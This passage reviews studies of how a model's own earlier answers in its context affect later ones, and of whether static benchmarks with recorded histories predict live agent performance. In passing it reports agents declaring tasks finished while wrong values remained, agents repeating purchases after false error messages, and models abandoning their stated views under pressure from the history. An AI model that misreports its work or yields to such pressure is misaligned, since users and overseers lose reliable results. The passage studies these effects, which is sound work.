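When the models made errors, they were mostly copying the wrong answer prefilled in their history. Questions in GPQA Diamond have four options, so a model that spread its errors evenly would choose the prefilled wrong option in about a third of them. Across seven small models, that option made up 45 to 87% of errors when it appeared twice in the history and 75 to 99% when it appeared ten times. Nam and colleagues had picked the option at random, so it was often an answer the model would have been unlikely to give by itself. The result probably overstates how far one ordinary mistake would spread, because few users would ask the same question ten times without comment, and identical turns are an easy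 pattern to continue.

The team also trained small models on prompts that contained deliberate mistakes. When given prefilled wrong answers, these models were 43% more accurate than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain did not necessarily carry over to live attempts, in which a model answers, reads its own answer and tries again. Mistakes in live attempts fall on problems the model finds hard, so even if it ignores its old answer, it still has to find the right one. A model can therefore improve on a recovery test that uses prefilled mistakes without getting better at correcting itself.

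### One instruction in several pieces

In the experiments above, the tester chooses the mistake. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) instead let the model make its own by giving it too little information at the start. They took instructions for six kinds of task (code, database queries, function calls, arithmetic problems, table captions and summaries) from existing benchmarks and cut each instruction into pieces. For example, an arithmetic problem about a house sale begins with a request to work out a friend's profit, and later messages give the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value.

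GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation. The model under test can reply with a question, a guess or a full solution. Whenever a reply contains a solution, the software grades it, and the conversation ends when a solution is right or no pieces remain. Counting the best attempt favours the piecemeal version, because a model that gets the whole instruction at once has only one attempt.

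All 15 models did worse when they received the instruction in pieces than when they received it whole. The headline scores are 90% for whole instructions and 65% for piecemeal ones, but the detailed results show a larger relative loss, averaging 39% across models and tasks. GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 73% on code and from 93% to 46% on database queries. As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Scores stayed at 95% of their original level, so the rewording and any information lost in splitting the instruction explain little of the drop.

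Consistency changed the most. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a good run (the 90th percentile) with a bad one (the 10th). The score of a good run fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The conversations they examined suggest that this happens because models tend to propose a complete solution before they have the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep that solution even when later messages contradict it.

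Thinking did not help here. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36% and 39%, about the same as models that answer directly. Their replies were a third longer than other models' replies, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said. This fits the contrast between the running sum and the failed solutions. In the running sum, a thinking model could work without going back to its past answers, but in a piecemeal task its old draft is an attempt at what the user still wants.

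The drop alone doesn't show that the model's past answers caused it, because delivering the instruction in pieces scatters the facts over several messages as well as leaving premature answers in the context. In a variant that helps separate these effects, the user says after the last piece that the earlier solutions were wrong, lists all the requirements again and asks for another try. Scores improved but stayed below those of the single-message control, even though this last message contains everything in the control. The remaining loss must come from the earlier conversation, and most of what the model contributed to that conversation is its failed attempts.

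The loss can also eliminate one model's lead over another. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the piecemeal method to questions that require several linked facts. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than a Gemma model when both received the whole question at once, but about the same when they received it in pieces. Giving models a search tool raised their scores but did not eliminate the loss.

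### Replacing past answers with a placeholder

Removing a model's past answers is a more direct way to test their effect. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with the same six kinds of task and first remeasured, with five models, how much scores fall when instructions arrive in pieces rather than whole. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with whole instructions, but Luna's score fell the least.

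They then took the finished piecemeal conversations, replaced every assistant answer before the last with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. Piecemeal delivery had lowered the average score by 0.186, so this recovered about a seventh of the loss.

The placeholder removes helpful answers along with harmful ones, and the average combines large effects in opposite directions, so past answers could account for more than a seventh of the problem. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls and fell by 0.133 on code. Code scores probably fell because the model no longer had an early draft to build on when a new requirement arrived. Four of the five models did better without their past answers, but DeepSeek V3.2 did worse by 0.149.

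Counts of individual conversations show the same pattern. Among the tasks with a simple right or wrong result, the original run had 595 failures and 1,329 successes. The placeholder turned 303 of the failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of the successes (14.7%) into failures, which raised the overall success rate from 69% to 75%.

Blanking out the answers also makes the context much shorter, which might itself explain the improvement. Li and colleagues tested this on 264 conversations by repeating "Acknowledged" until each placeholder had as many words as the answer it replaced. The gain was 0.068 with the long placeholders and 0.069 with the short ones. The uncertainty in the difference is about ±0.04, which is not small compared with the gain, but the shorter context is not the main explanation.

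To find out which answers matter, the team replaced them one at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse with the instruction given in pieces than with the whole instruction. Each time, they kept the conversation up to that point, replaced one of the model's answers with "Acknowledged", and had the model write all the later answers again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Among conversations on tasks with a right or wrong result, 48.4% had a replacement that turned failure into success.

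These two percentages are less impressive than they sound, partly because each conversation offered about six answers to replace and one success was enough to count. Of the individual replacements, 31.5% helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% did harm. The sample also consists of conversations that had gone badly, and some of those would go better if they were simply rerun. Laban and colleagues found that good and bad runs of a piecemeal conversation still differed by about 30 points at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness. Li's team used the same setting, and when it repeated 60 of its strongest replacements twice more, 72% had the same kind of effect all three times. Rerunning the conversations with nothing replaced would show how much of the 63.7% is due to chance. Chance is less of a problem for the average gain of 0.027, because the 2,973 conversations include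 successes as well as failures.

The harmful answers were no more likely to appear near the end of a conversation than near the beginning, so a rule such as keeping only the last few turns would not selectively remove them.

Li's test is partly static because it replays the user's recorded messages. In the original conversation, the simulated user chose the next piece partly in response to what the model had said. If the model asked about the price and the user supplied it, the edited history shows "Acknowledged" in place of the question, followed by the user's answer. A real user might also have written something different after a different reply. The test therefore measures only the direct effect of past answers on the final one, and leaves out any harm or benefit that comes through the user's reactions.

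### Earlier answers in ordinary conversations

Piecemeal instructions are a stress test in which every message bears on the same task, whereas real conversations often change topic. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used logged conversations between people and chatbots and had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, write the next reply. The models saw either the full history or one of four reduced versions: the user's messages with every past answer blanked out, the user's messages with a one-sentence summary of each past answer, only the latest exchange, or only the current message. GPT-5 judged which reply was better, and its verdicts agreed with human annotators' at least 90% of the time.

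Much of the history was unnecessary, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense without any of it. Replacing the model's earlier answers with one-sentence summaries often led to better replies than keeping them in full. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping the whole conversation, with about an eighth of the text. Blanking out all past answers lowered quality modestly, while also deleting the user's earlier messages lowered it a lot.

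In the main experiment, the past answers came from the logs and had been written by another chatbot. Huang and colleagues also ran a version with each model's own answers, where blanking them out often made no difference to quality. They also gave the models arithmetic problems in pieces, and all four recovered part of their lost accuracy when they could no longer see their past answers.

A model's earlier answers can cause errors in later ones if they stay in the context. In one conversation, the user first asked for code that groups data points with a method called UMAP, and later asked for code that uses another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug that did not appear when the old answer was left out of the context. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as annotator, found faults of this general kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%),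 and 39% of the conversations had at least one.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the past answers with random text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 write the faulty replies again. All 96 faults in the three most common categories disappeared. The test shows that length alone doesn't produce these faults, but this result was close to guaranteed, because the annotator was looking for errors carried over from past answers and those answers had been removed.

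*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, compares histories with and without the assistant's turns. Including those turns helped models keep to minor constraints that were easy to overlook. In tasks that required tracking a changing state, models drifted less when they saw only the user's messages. A third type of task showed little difference. Removing all past answers is therefore a crude remedy, and whether a test with blanked-out or gold histories overstates a model's ability depends on the task.

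### When the mistake is also in the database

All these edits change only text, but an agent's mistakes also affect files, databases and reservations. If a tester rewrites the booking agent's history so that the agent appears to have booked the flight for 3 April, the reservation is still for 4 March, and the agent now has no reason to look for the problem.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up options with tools and entering a choice for each square. The team saved the state at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value. They then restored each state exactly, with the wrong value still in the grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from one of several versions of the agent's history. They scored each continuation by the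 share of the next few unfinished squares that ended up correct.

The score was 50% with the original history. It rose to 66% when a note from the user pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, but was about 51% with a note of the same length that had no useful content. In another version, the team edited the agent's own past action so that it seemed to have entered the correct value. The score then fell to 44%, lower than with the original history, even though the edited history contained the right answer and no visible error. A model that simply copied whatever value it saw would have done better with the edited history than with the original.

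The agent may treat the history as a list of what remains to be done and not return to a square that seems finished. This can explain at most part of the loss, because more of it fell on other squares than on the falsified one. The comparison between the note and the cleaned-up action also can't show whether truth or apparent authorship made the difference, because the note was true and came from the user, while the action was false and appeared to be the agent's own.

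A second experiment varies the database as well as the text. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed some data. They either kept the change or undid it, and they either kept the message reporting success or replaced it with an error message. The agents then finished the task at these rates:

| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
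|---|---|---|
| Message reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Message reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The agents did best when the message matched the database. The same success message lowered the completion rate by 17 points when it was false and raised it by 10 points when it was true. The team repeated the experiment with six more models, and in six of the eight models overall, the effect of the message clearly depended on the state of the database. A false error message can also lead an agent to repeat a change that had already succeeded, which for the booking agent would mean buying a second ticket. When the original change had added an entry to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of its runs after a false error message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

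These mismatches also arise without tampering. Agents declared 1,074 runs on the grid task finished, but 393 of them still contained a wrong value that the agent's history recorded as successfully entered. A gold history is safe in a question-and-answer test, where nothing exists outside the text. In an agent test, the tester has to correct the environment as well as the history. Otherwise, the agent faces a situation that its own mistakes would not have produced.

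### Cause, authorship and the models involved

The running-sum experiment shows that wrong answers in the assistant's turns cause further errors, beyond any effect of length, in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and in larger ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, when they answer without thinking. For reasoning models, the effect depends on the task. The effect was absent when they could work without their old answers, but severe for some models when the history contained a failed attempt at the same problem.

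Most of this evidence concerns text that the model under test did not write. The wrong totals were artificial, the repeated wrong answers in the multiple-choice tests were chosen at random, and most of the failed solutions and all of the grid histories came from other models. For coding and spatial problems, Nam and colleagues used the model's own most common wrong answer where it had one, but they made up the conversation around it. These experiments therefore show the effect of a wrong answer in the assistant's position, which is not quite the same as the effect of a mistake the model has just made itself. The position itself does seem to matter. When Nam and colleagues put 56 controversial claims to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models abandoned their usual view in 28% of answers if an earlier assistant turn took the opposite side, and in 18% if the user did. GPT-5.2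 once apologised for random text that had been placed in its own turns, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". Histories from other agents can shift an agent's goals as well as its answers.

Li's study offers the broadest evidence about answers that the models wrote themselves. Across its six kinds of task, past answers on balance harmed the performance of GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, but helped DeepSeek V3.2. All of these tasks are conversations that end in a single piece of text. For agents that act over many steps, Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures and judged that 20% on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop looked like self-conditioning. These percentages are estimates, because they did not edit the earlier mistakes to test whether those caused the later ones.

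These experiments did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Testers cannot infer the effect for a new model from results on an older one, because even the sign of the effect differs between DeepSeek V3.2 and the other four models in Li's study. To measure the effect, a tester would have to edit the new model's own histories and, if the model works as an agent, restore its files and databases to the matching state each time.

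## Static and live tests of the same skills compared

Editing a model's histories shows how its past mistakes affect it, but evaluators must redo the work for every new model. Someone choosing between two agents usually just wants to know whether the one with the higher static score will also do better live. The most direct evidence comes from web agents, because several teams have run the same agents on the same tasks in both static and live tests.

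### Matching a recorded path

Mind2Web is a collection of more than 2,000 web tasks on 137 websites, such as renting a truck at the lowest rate. The dataset contains the actions people took to carry out each task and copies of the pages they saw. In the static test, an agent reads the task, a saved page and the earlier recorded actions, then names the next action. It gets credit only if it picks the same page element as the person did and does the same thing with it. The next step starts from the next recorded page, whatever the agent answered.

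Testing an agent against a recording can overstate its ability, because the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. It can also be unfair, because the recording contains only one way of doing the task and the agent may be marked wrong for using another valid one.

*GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a small example of how testing against a single recorded path can mislead. At one step, an agent can take the recorded action, another action that works equally well, or a wrong one. The first agent chooses these with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the second with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second agent is twice as likely to match the recorded action (0.4 against 0.2), but less likely to act correctly (0.5 against 0.9).

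Whether the test flatters or punishes an agent overall depends on how the tester adds up the steps. Under the strictest rule, the agent passes a task only if every step matches. Write $h_t^*$ for the recorded history at step $t$ and $a_t^*$ for the recorded action. The chance of passing is then

$$M = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t^* \mid h_t^*)$$

If the website responds as it did during the recording, $M$ is also the chance that the agent follows the whole recorded path when it runs live, because its history stays the same as the recorded one as long as every action matches. The recorded path is one way to succeed and there may be others, so the live success rate is at least $M$. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) therefore calls the strict score a lower bound, and cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when it ran live.

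Correct histories therefore can't inflate the strict score, but they can inflate more lenient scores, such as one that allows a single wrong step. After a mistake, the static test still gives the agent the correct history for the next step, while on a live website the agent has to continue from the page where the mistake left it.

### Rankings that reverse on live websites

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, ran four agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, first against the recordings and then on the live websites. In the live runs, a person watched for actions with real consequences and judged whether the agent had completed the task. One agent was FLAN-T5-XL, a small model that they had fine-tuned on Mind2Web's training tasks. Another was GPT-4, which read only the pages' text. The team's own system, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4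 that can read screenshots. The fourth was SeeAct with a person identifying which element the model meant. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 90, that each agent passed:

| Agent | Live | Recorded, no error allowed | Recorded, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with human help | 46 | 12 | 25 |
| SeeAct | 34 | 3 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8 | 4 | 22 |

All four agents did better live than under the strict rule, as the lower bound implies. The lenient score overstates FLAN-T5's live success almost threefold and understates SeeAct's by about the same factor, so no single correction would fix it.

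Zheng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 overtook FLAN-T5 on live websites. The fine-tuned FLAN-T5 matched between 39% and 54% of recorded steps in the three parts of the static test, while GPT-4 matched between 27% and 32%. On live websites, GPT-4 completed 12 of 90 tasks and FLAN-T5 completed 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison between FLAN-T5 and SeeAct is much more convincing. FLAN-T5 matched more steps than SeeAct in all three parts of the static test (53.5% against 40.2% in the first), yet SeeAct completed 34 live tasks.

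Zheng and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to the many workable plans that a recording leaves out. Fine-tuning probably widened it, because a model trained on the annotators' actions learns their habits as well as the task, and the matching rule gives credit for both. The static test also could not measure error correction, because a recording without mistakes gives the agent nothing to correct. GPT-4V showed this skill in one example, where it noticed that a phone number was in the wrong format and planned a correction.

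These agents are long out of date, and a second study only partly supports the reversal. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared three agents on 40 tasks. MindAct, another small model fine-tuned on Mind2Web, matched 44% of recorded steps, compared with 28% for GPT-4 and 16% for GPT-3.5. On live websites, the agents practically tied, with MindAct completing three tasks and the other two completing four each. They differed more clearly in partial progress. MindAct reached 26% of the milestones that the researchers had marked as necessary for any successful run, compared with 35% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for GPT-4.

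Part of MindAct's decline may be due to changes in the websites rather than to whose history it read. The live test took place about a year after the release of Mind2Web, and Pan and colleagues found that 96 of the 780 tasks they checked (12%) were no longer possible. A model fine-tuned on the old pages might also have done badly on a static test made from the new ones. The strict recorded score is a lower bound on live success only if the websites have not changed, and MindAct is the only agent in either study whose live success was below that score (three tasks against four).

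Both studies compared a small fine-tuned model with large general ones, and Zheng's FLAN-T5 agent followed MindAct's method. The studies are good evidence that static scores can mislead in such comparisons, but they provide little evidence of how often rankings reverse among similar agents.

In *UItron*, a study of agents for phones and computers, the ranking did not change. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UItron*, tested three fine-tuned agents on tasks in popular Chinese phone apps:

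| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Recorded tasks passed | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

The tasks averaged five steps, and the share of recorded tasks passed is close to the step score raised to the fifth power, which gives 28%, 39% and 42%. This formula fits because it assumes that agents cannot correct errors, and the static rule allows no corrections. The live scores are 4 to 10 points higher, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the freedom to explore and to go back after a wrong step.

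They did not separate recovery from alternative routes, and the two tests differed in other ways. The live version kept only 86 of the 109 recorded tasks because some apps had login problems. It also used GPT-4o to judge whether each run had succeeded. Easier tasks or a lenient judge could account for some of the gain.

### Accepting more than one correct action

A tester can reduce the unfairness of a single path without running anything live, by recording several acceptable actions at each step. *MobiBench* (2025) does this for tasks from AndroidWorld, a live test in which agents operate phone apps. It compares four ways of scoring the same agent: the live test, one recorded path, a recording with several branches, and human judgement. The recording with several branches reached 94.7% agreement with the human evaluators, about as high as the live test. *MobiBench* reports an 88.8% improvement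 over a single path. The live test took about five times as long to run.

The exception was complex tasks, where the score with several branches tended to be too high. Once the test accepts alternative routes, the main error left should be the advantage the agent gets from being given correct histories, and it should matter most in long tasks. *MobiBench* notes that live agents can wander onto longer and more complicated paths. Accepting more answers wouldn't remove the advantage, because the agent still never starts from a page it reached by mistake.

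*OpenCUA* (2025), which presents open models for operating desktop computers, also accepts several actions per step in its static test of 100 tasks. Success on a live benchmark rose with the step score following a power law, roughly in proportion to the score raised to a fixed power. The same relation would be expected if errors compounded and the agent never repaired them. The live runs were limited to 15 steps, which leaves an agent little time to recover from errors, so the agreement might be weaker with a higher limit.

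The relation can be much looser. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) lists both kinds of score for six models. The rank correlation between recorded steps matched and AndroidWorld success is 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. (A semi-online version, which keeps the model's own actions in the history, raises it to 0.77.) Six models are too few to rule out chance, but one pair is striking:

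- Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched 56.7% of recorded steps and completed 13% of the live tasks.
- Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched 54.5% of recorded steps and completed 52% of the live tasks.

A developer with only the static scores would have thought these two models about equally good. Three models at the top of the list completed 65.9% to 67.0% of the live tasks, although their static scores ranged from 65% to 74%.

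### Long-context tests and agent tasks

Step-matching tests use the same tasks as the live tests, but developers also draw conclusions about agents from static tests of a general skill, such as reading long documents. An agent's context can grow to a hundred thousand tokens or more, so it seems reasonable to expect models that handle long documents well to make better agents.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested this expectation with ten models, from GPT-OSS-120B to GPT-5. They used three static long-context tests: LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR. For the live tests, they built General AgentBench from 496 existing tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. The agent is given the tools for all these areas at once and has to work out which ones it needs. They report consistently weak correlations between the static tests and the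 agent tasks. The main exception was a moderate correlation between MRCR and the reasoning tasks, which involve long documents but no tools.

These correlations are hard to interpret because they compare differences between models rather than the models' scores. For each pair of models, the researchers took the absolute difference in static score and the absolute difference in agent score, then correlated the two sets of differences. Taken literally, this method ignores which model was ahead. If one model led by 20 points on the static test and trailed by 20 on the agent tasks, the pair would count as agreement. A weak correlation on this measure therefore doesn't show that static scores fail to rank agents.

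The average static and agent scores that Li and colleagues published correlate moderately, at about 0.46, but with only ten models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest static average but came sixth on the agent tasks, and without it the correlation is about 0.7. The correlation is also about 0.7 with all ten models if each agent gets only the tools for the task at hand. The data therefore don't settle whether static long-context scores are nearly useless or quite informative, and the answer seems to depend on how the live test presents its tools.

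Different static tests may also predict different agent tasks. *TrajLong* (2026) compares five differently trained variants of Qwen3-14B. Scores on MRCR, which tests retrieval from long texts, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with BrowseComp but a negative correlation with two coding benchmarks. Scores on CorpusQA, which requires combining evidence from many places, had a correlation of 0.70 with SWE-bench Verified. Each correlation is unreliable because it is based on only five variants, but the pattern suggests that averaging all long-context tests would discard useful information.

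General knowledge and reasoning tests appear to predict agent performance even less well. *APTBench* (2025) reports that scores on MMLU, BBH, EvalPlus, MATH and GSM8K correlate only weakly with scores on four agent benchmarks, and that most of the correlations are negative. Saturation probably explains some of this. When every strong model gets nearly all the school mathematics in GSM8K right, the small differences between their scores provide little information about their other abilities.

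### Choosing the questions that predict best

The best evidence in favour of static tests comes from selecting individual questions instead of averaging whole benchmarks. The team behind *PACE* collected the scores of 14 models on some 44,000 questions from 19 inexpensive benchmarks. It also had their scores on four agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified and its multimodal version (fixing software bugs), SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug) and GAIA (answering questions with the help of tools and the web). For each agent benchmark, the method builds a static test of 100 questions:

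1. For every question, compute the rank correlation between the models' scores on it and their scores on the agent benchmark. Ignore the sign, since a question that better agents tend to get wrong is also informative.
2. Fill part of the test with the questions that have the strongest correlations.
3. For the rest, multiply each question's correlation by its leverage, a measure of how much it contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores, and take the questions with the highest products.
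4. For each of the two groups, fit a linear formula that turns a model's answers into a predicted agent score. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two.

With so many questions and so few models, thousands of questions will correlate with the agent scores by chance. Lasso, a method that selects questions and fits the formula at the same time, reproduced the known agent scores with an average error of about half a percentage point. The average error rose to 5.7 points when it predicted scores for models that were not used to fit it.

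The *PACE* team therefore tested its own method by leaving out one model at a time. It chose the questions and fitted the formula on the other 13, then predicted the missing model's agent score:

| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
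| SWT-Bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

Static questions predict agent performance with an average error of 3.8 points. Running a random sample of the real agent tasks predicts it equally well but costs about a hundred times as much. With only 25 static questions, the average error is 4.0 points. These results count heavily against the strong claim that static inputs cannot capture how an agent performs.

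The *PACE* results don't contradict *APTBench*. A benchmark's average gives every question the same weight, including the many that all strong models get right. *PACE* discards those questions, and its formula can give a question a negative weight. The answers to individual questions can therefore help predict how well a model does on agent tasks, even if models with higher average scores tend to do worse on those tasks.

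It is less certain how well the method would work for a truly new model, because 11 of the 14 models had at least one relative from the same developer in the set. When the team left out Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the formula was still fitted to data from Opus 4.5, and when it left out Kimi K2.5, the data still included Kimi K2. The team warns that errors may grow for a model with a different architecture or training method, and recommends refitting the formula regularly. All the agent scores also came from one scaffold, OpenHands, so the experiment does not show whether the predictions would hold with different tools or prompts.

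The choice of questions is another reason for caution. For SWE-bench Verified, where the agent repairs code and sees no images, 63 of the 100 questions come from two tests of visual puzzles and web pages. The team says it chose these questions because they separate the strongest models most sharply. They predict coding scores by indicating general ability, so a developer who improved a model's ability to interpret images would raise its predicted coding score without making it better at coding. Anyone who knew the 100 questions could also train a model on them, a risk the team mentions.

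### Rankings, scores and failures

A static test can predict models' scores closely and still rank the models badly. On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso missed unseen models' scores by 2.8 points on average, but its rank correlation was 0.15. The 14 models had similar scores on that benchmark, so guessing near the middle gives a small error for any of them. *PACE* has an only slightly lower error there, 2.1 points, but ranks the models far better. An error of under 3 points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the models' scores are.

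In the *UItron* study, by contrast, the strict recorded scores ranked the three agents correctly but were too low for all of them. Those scores would be enough to choose an agent, but not to decide whether the best one is reliable enough to use.

Even a live benchmark can fail to predict how well an agent works with people. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared gains on seven software benchmarks with changes in users' ratings of coding agents on similar work. The correlation was moderate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.66, but it was −0.11 between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Seven benchmarks are a small sample, but the second result suggests that what users value in an agent can differ from what raises its score on tasks it does alone.

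Static tests are better than live ones for diagnosing some agent failures. Every model faces the same page, so a tester can change one part of the procedure and see the effect. When Zheng and colleagues had people identify the element that GPT-4V was describing, its step score on one set of 30 tasks rose from 39% to 62%. The model had often described the right next step but failed to select the right element, which would have been harder to establish from live runs that had each gone wrong in a different place.

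Other failures appear only in live tests. In General AgentBench, many agents did worse when they were given the tools for every kind of task at once. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 40% of its tool calls in a customer-service benchmark, and about half in a web-browsing one, to tools meant for other kinds of task. Cutting the tool list from 42,000 tokens to 24,000 hardly changed the model's score on the tool-use tasks, so the longer context was not the main reason for the drop. A static long-context test measures how well a model handles long inputs, but it gives the model no wrong tools to call.

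## Recorded tasks replayed with the model's own history

A live test needs something that reacts to the agent, such as a working website or a person playing the customer. Testers who have only recordings can make a static test partly live by keeping the recorded questions or screens but filling the history with the model's own outputs instead of the correct ones. This takes little more effort than an ordinary static test.

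A recorded reply may not fit what the agent under test has said. Suppose that in a recorded booking conversation, the clerk offers a direct flight at 9:15 and the customer replies, "Yes, the 9:15, please." The agent under test searches the wrong day and offers a connection instead. If the tester then plays the recorded reply, the customer accepts a flight that the agent never mentioned.

### Gold history, predicted history and rewritten questions

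Researchers ran into this problem in conversational question answering, before language models worked as agents. In QuAC, a dataset of such conversations, one person asks about a passage of text without seeing it. Another person answers by copying words from the passage, or says that it doesn't contain the answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, compared several ways of testing a model on this task. Let $D$ be the passage, $Q_i^*$ and $A_i^*$ the recorded question and answer at turn $i$, and $A_i$ the answer of the model $\pi$. The main versions are:

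$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{live:}\quad & A_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid D, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1}, Q_i)\\
\text{gold history:}\quad & A_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid D, Q_1^*, A_1^*, \dots, Q_{i-1}^*, A_{i-1}^*, Q_i^*)\\
\text{predicted history:}\quad & A_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid D, Q_1^*, A_1, \dots, Q_{i-1}^*, A_{i-1}, Q_i^*)\\
\text{rewritten questions:}\quad & A_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid D, \tilde Q_1, A_1, \dots, \tilde Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1}, \tilde Q_i)
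\end{aligned}
$$

In the live version, a person writes each question $Q_i$ after reading the model's earlier answers. In the last version, $\tilde Q_i$ is the recorded question, reworded if it no longer makes sense after the model's earlier answers. *Do not let the history haunt you* (Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) had already tested models with their own predicted answers as the history, and found that compounding errors lowered their scores significantly.

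Li and colleagues had people hold 1,446 conversations with four models to find out which automatic test comes closest to live use. The models were BERT, a simple baseline, and GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD, which each add a mechanism for relating a question to earlier turns. The conversations produced 15,059 question-answer pairs, and other people then checked the answers against the passage under discussion.

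| Model | Live (accuracy) | Gold history | Predicted history | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6 | 63.2 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| GraphFlow | 81.0 | 64.9 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| HAM | 87.8 | 65.4 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| ExCorD | 87.9 | 67.7 | 61.2 | 61.9 |

The automatic scores measure how many words the answer shares with the recorded one, so only the ranking of the models can be compared with the live results. GraphFlow scored higher than BERT with gold history but lower in live conversations. ExCorD also scored 2.3 points higher than HAM with gold history, but people found the two equally accurate. Both versions that use the model's own answers ranked GraphFlow below BERT, as the live test did.

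### Why BERT overtook GraphFlow

The reversal is weaker evidence against gold history than it looks. BERT's live lead is 1.6 points on about 3,700 questions per model, which could be chance. The lead also depends on what people asked. BERT declared 42.3% of its questions unanswerable, and GraphFlow 14.7%. People who get no answer have nothing to follow up, so they tend to ask open questions or ones that the passage doesn't cover. As a result, 34.6% of the questions to BERT were unanswerable, compared with 20.6% of those to GraphFlow.

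BERT correctly declined 95.2% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 72.5% for GraphFlow, but got only 75.9% of the others right, compared with GraphFlow's 83.2%. With GraphFlow's mix of questions, BERT would have scored about 79.9%, slightly below GraphFlow's 81.0%. BERT's refusals had steered people towards unanswerable questions, which it was good at declining. A user who wants information would probably prefer GraphFlow.

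Gold history still ranks the models poorly when only answerable questions are counted, putting GraphFlow first of the four by a very small margin although human judgements put it third. Predicted history gives the same order as the human judgements. When all questions are included, though, its agreement with the live ranking is partly a coincidence. The recorded questions contain the same share of unanswerable ones for every model, so BERT can't gain from an easier mix. GraphFlow falls behind because it correctly declines only 33% of unanswerable questions when it reads its own answers, compared with 59% with gold history and 72.5% in live conversations.

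### Recorded questions that no longer fit

Li and colleagues read 100 replayed conversations with ExCorD, the best of the four models, and found that its own answers had made 23% of the recorded questions invalid. They distinguish three kinds:

- **A reference with nothing to refer to (44.0%).** Asked for a band's first song, the recorded answerer named it, but the model said that it couldn't answer. The next recorded question is "How did it fare?"
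- **A question that doesn't follow from the conversation (39.1%).** The recorded answer said that the preacher Billy Graham had caught mumps. The model's answer mentioned only a period of recuperation, and the next question asks whether he retired after his mumps diagnosis.
- **A question whose correct answer has changed (16.9%).** One band member's return was the recorded answer to an open question, while the model mentioned another member's departure. The next question asks what happened after "this change in crew", which is now a different change.

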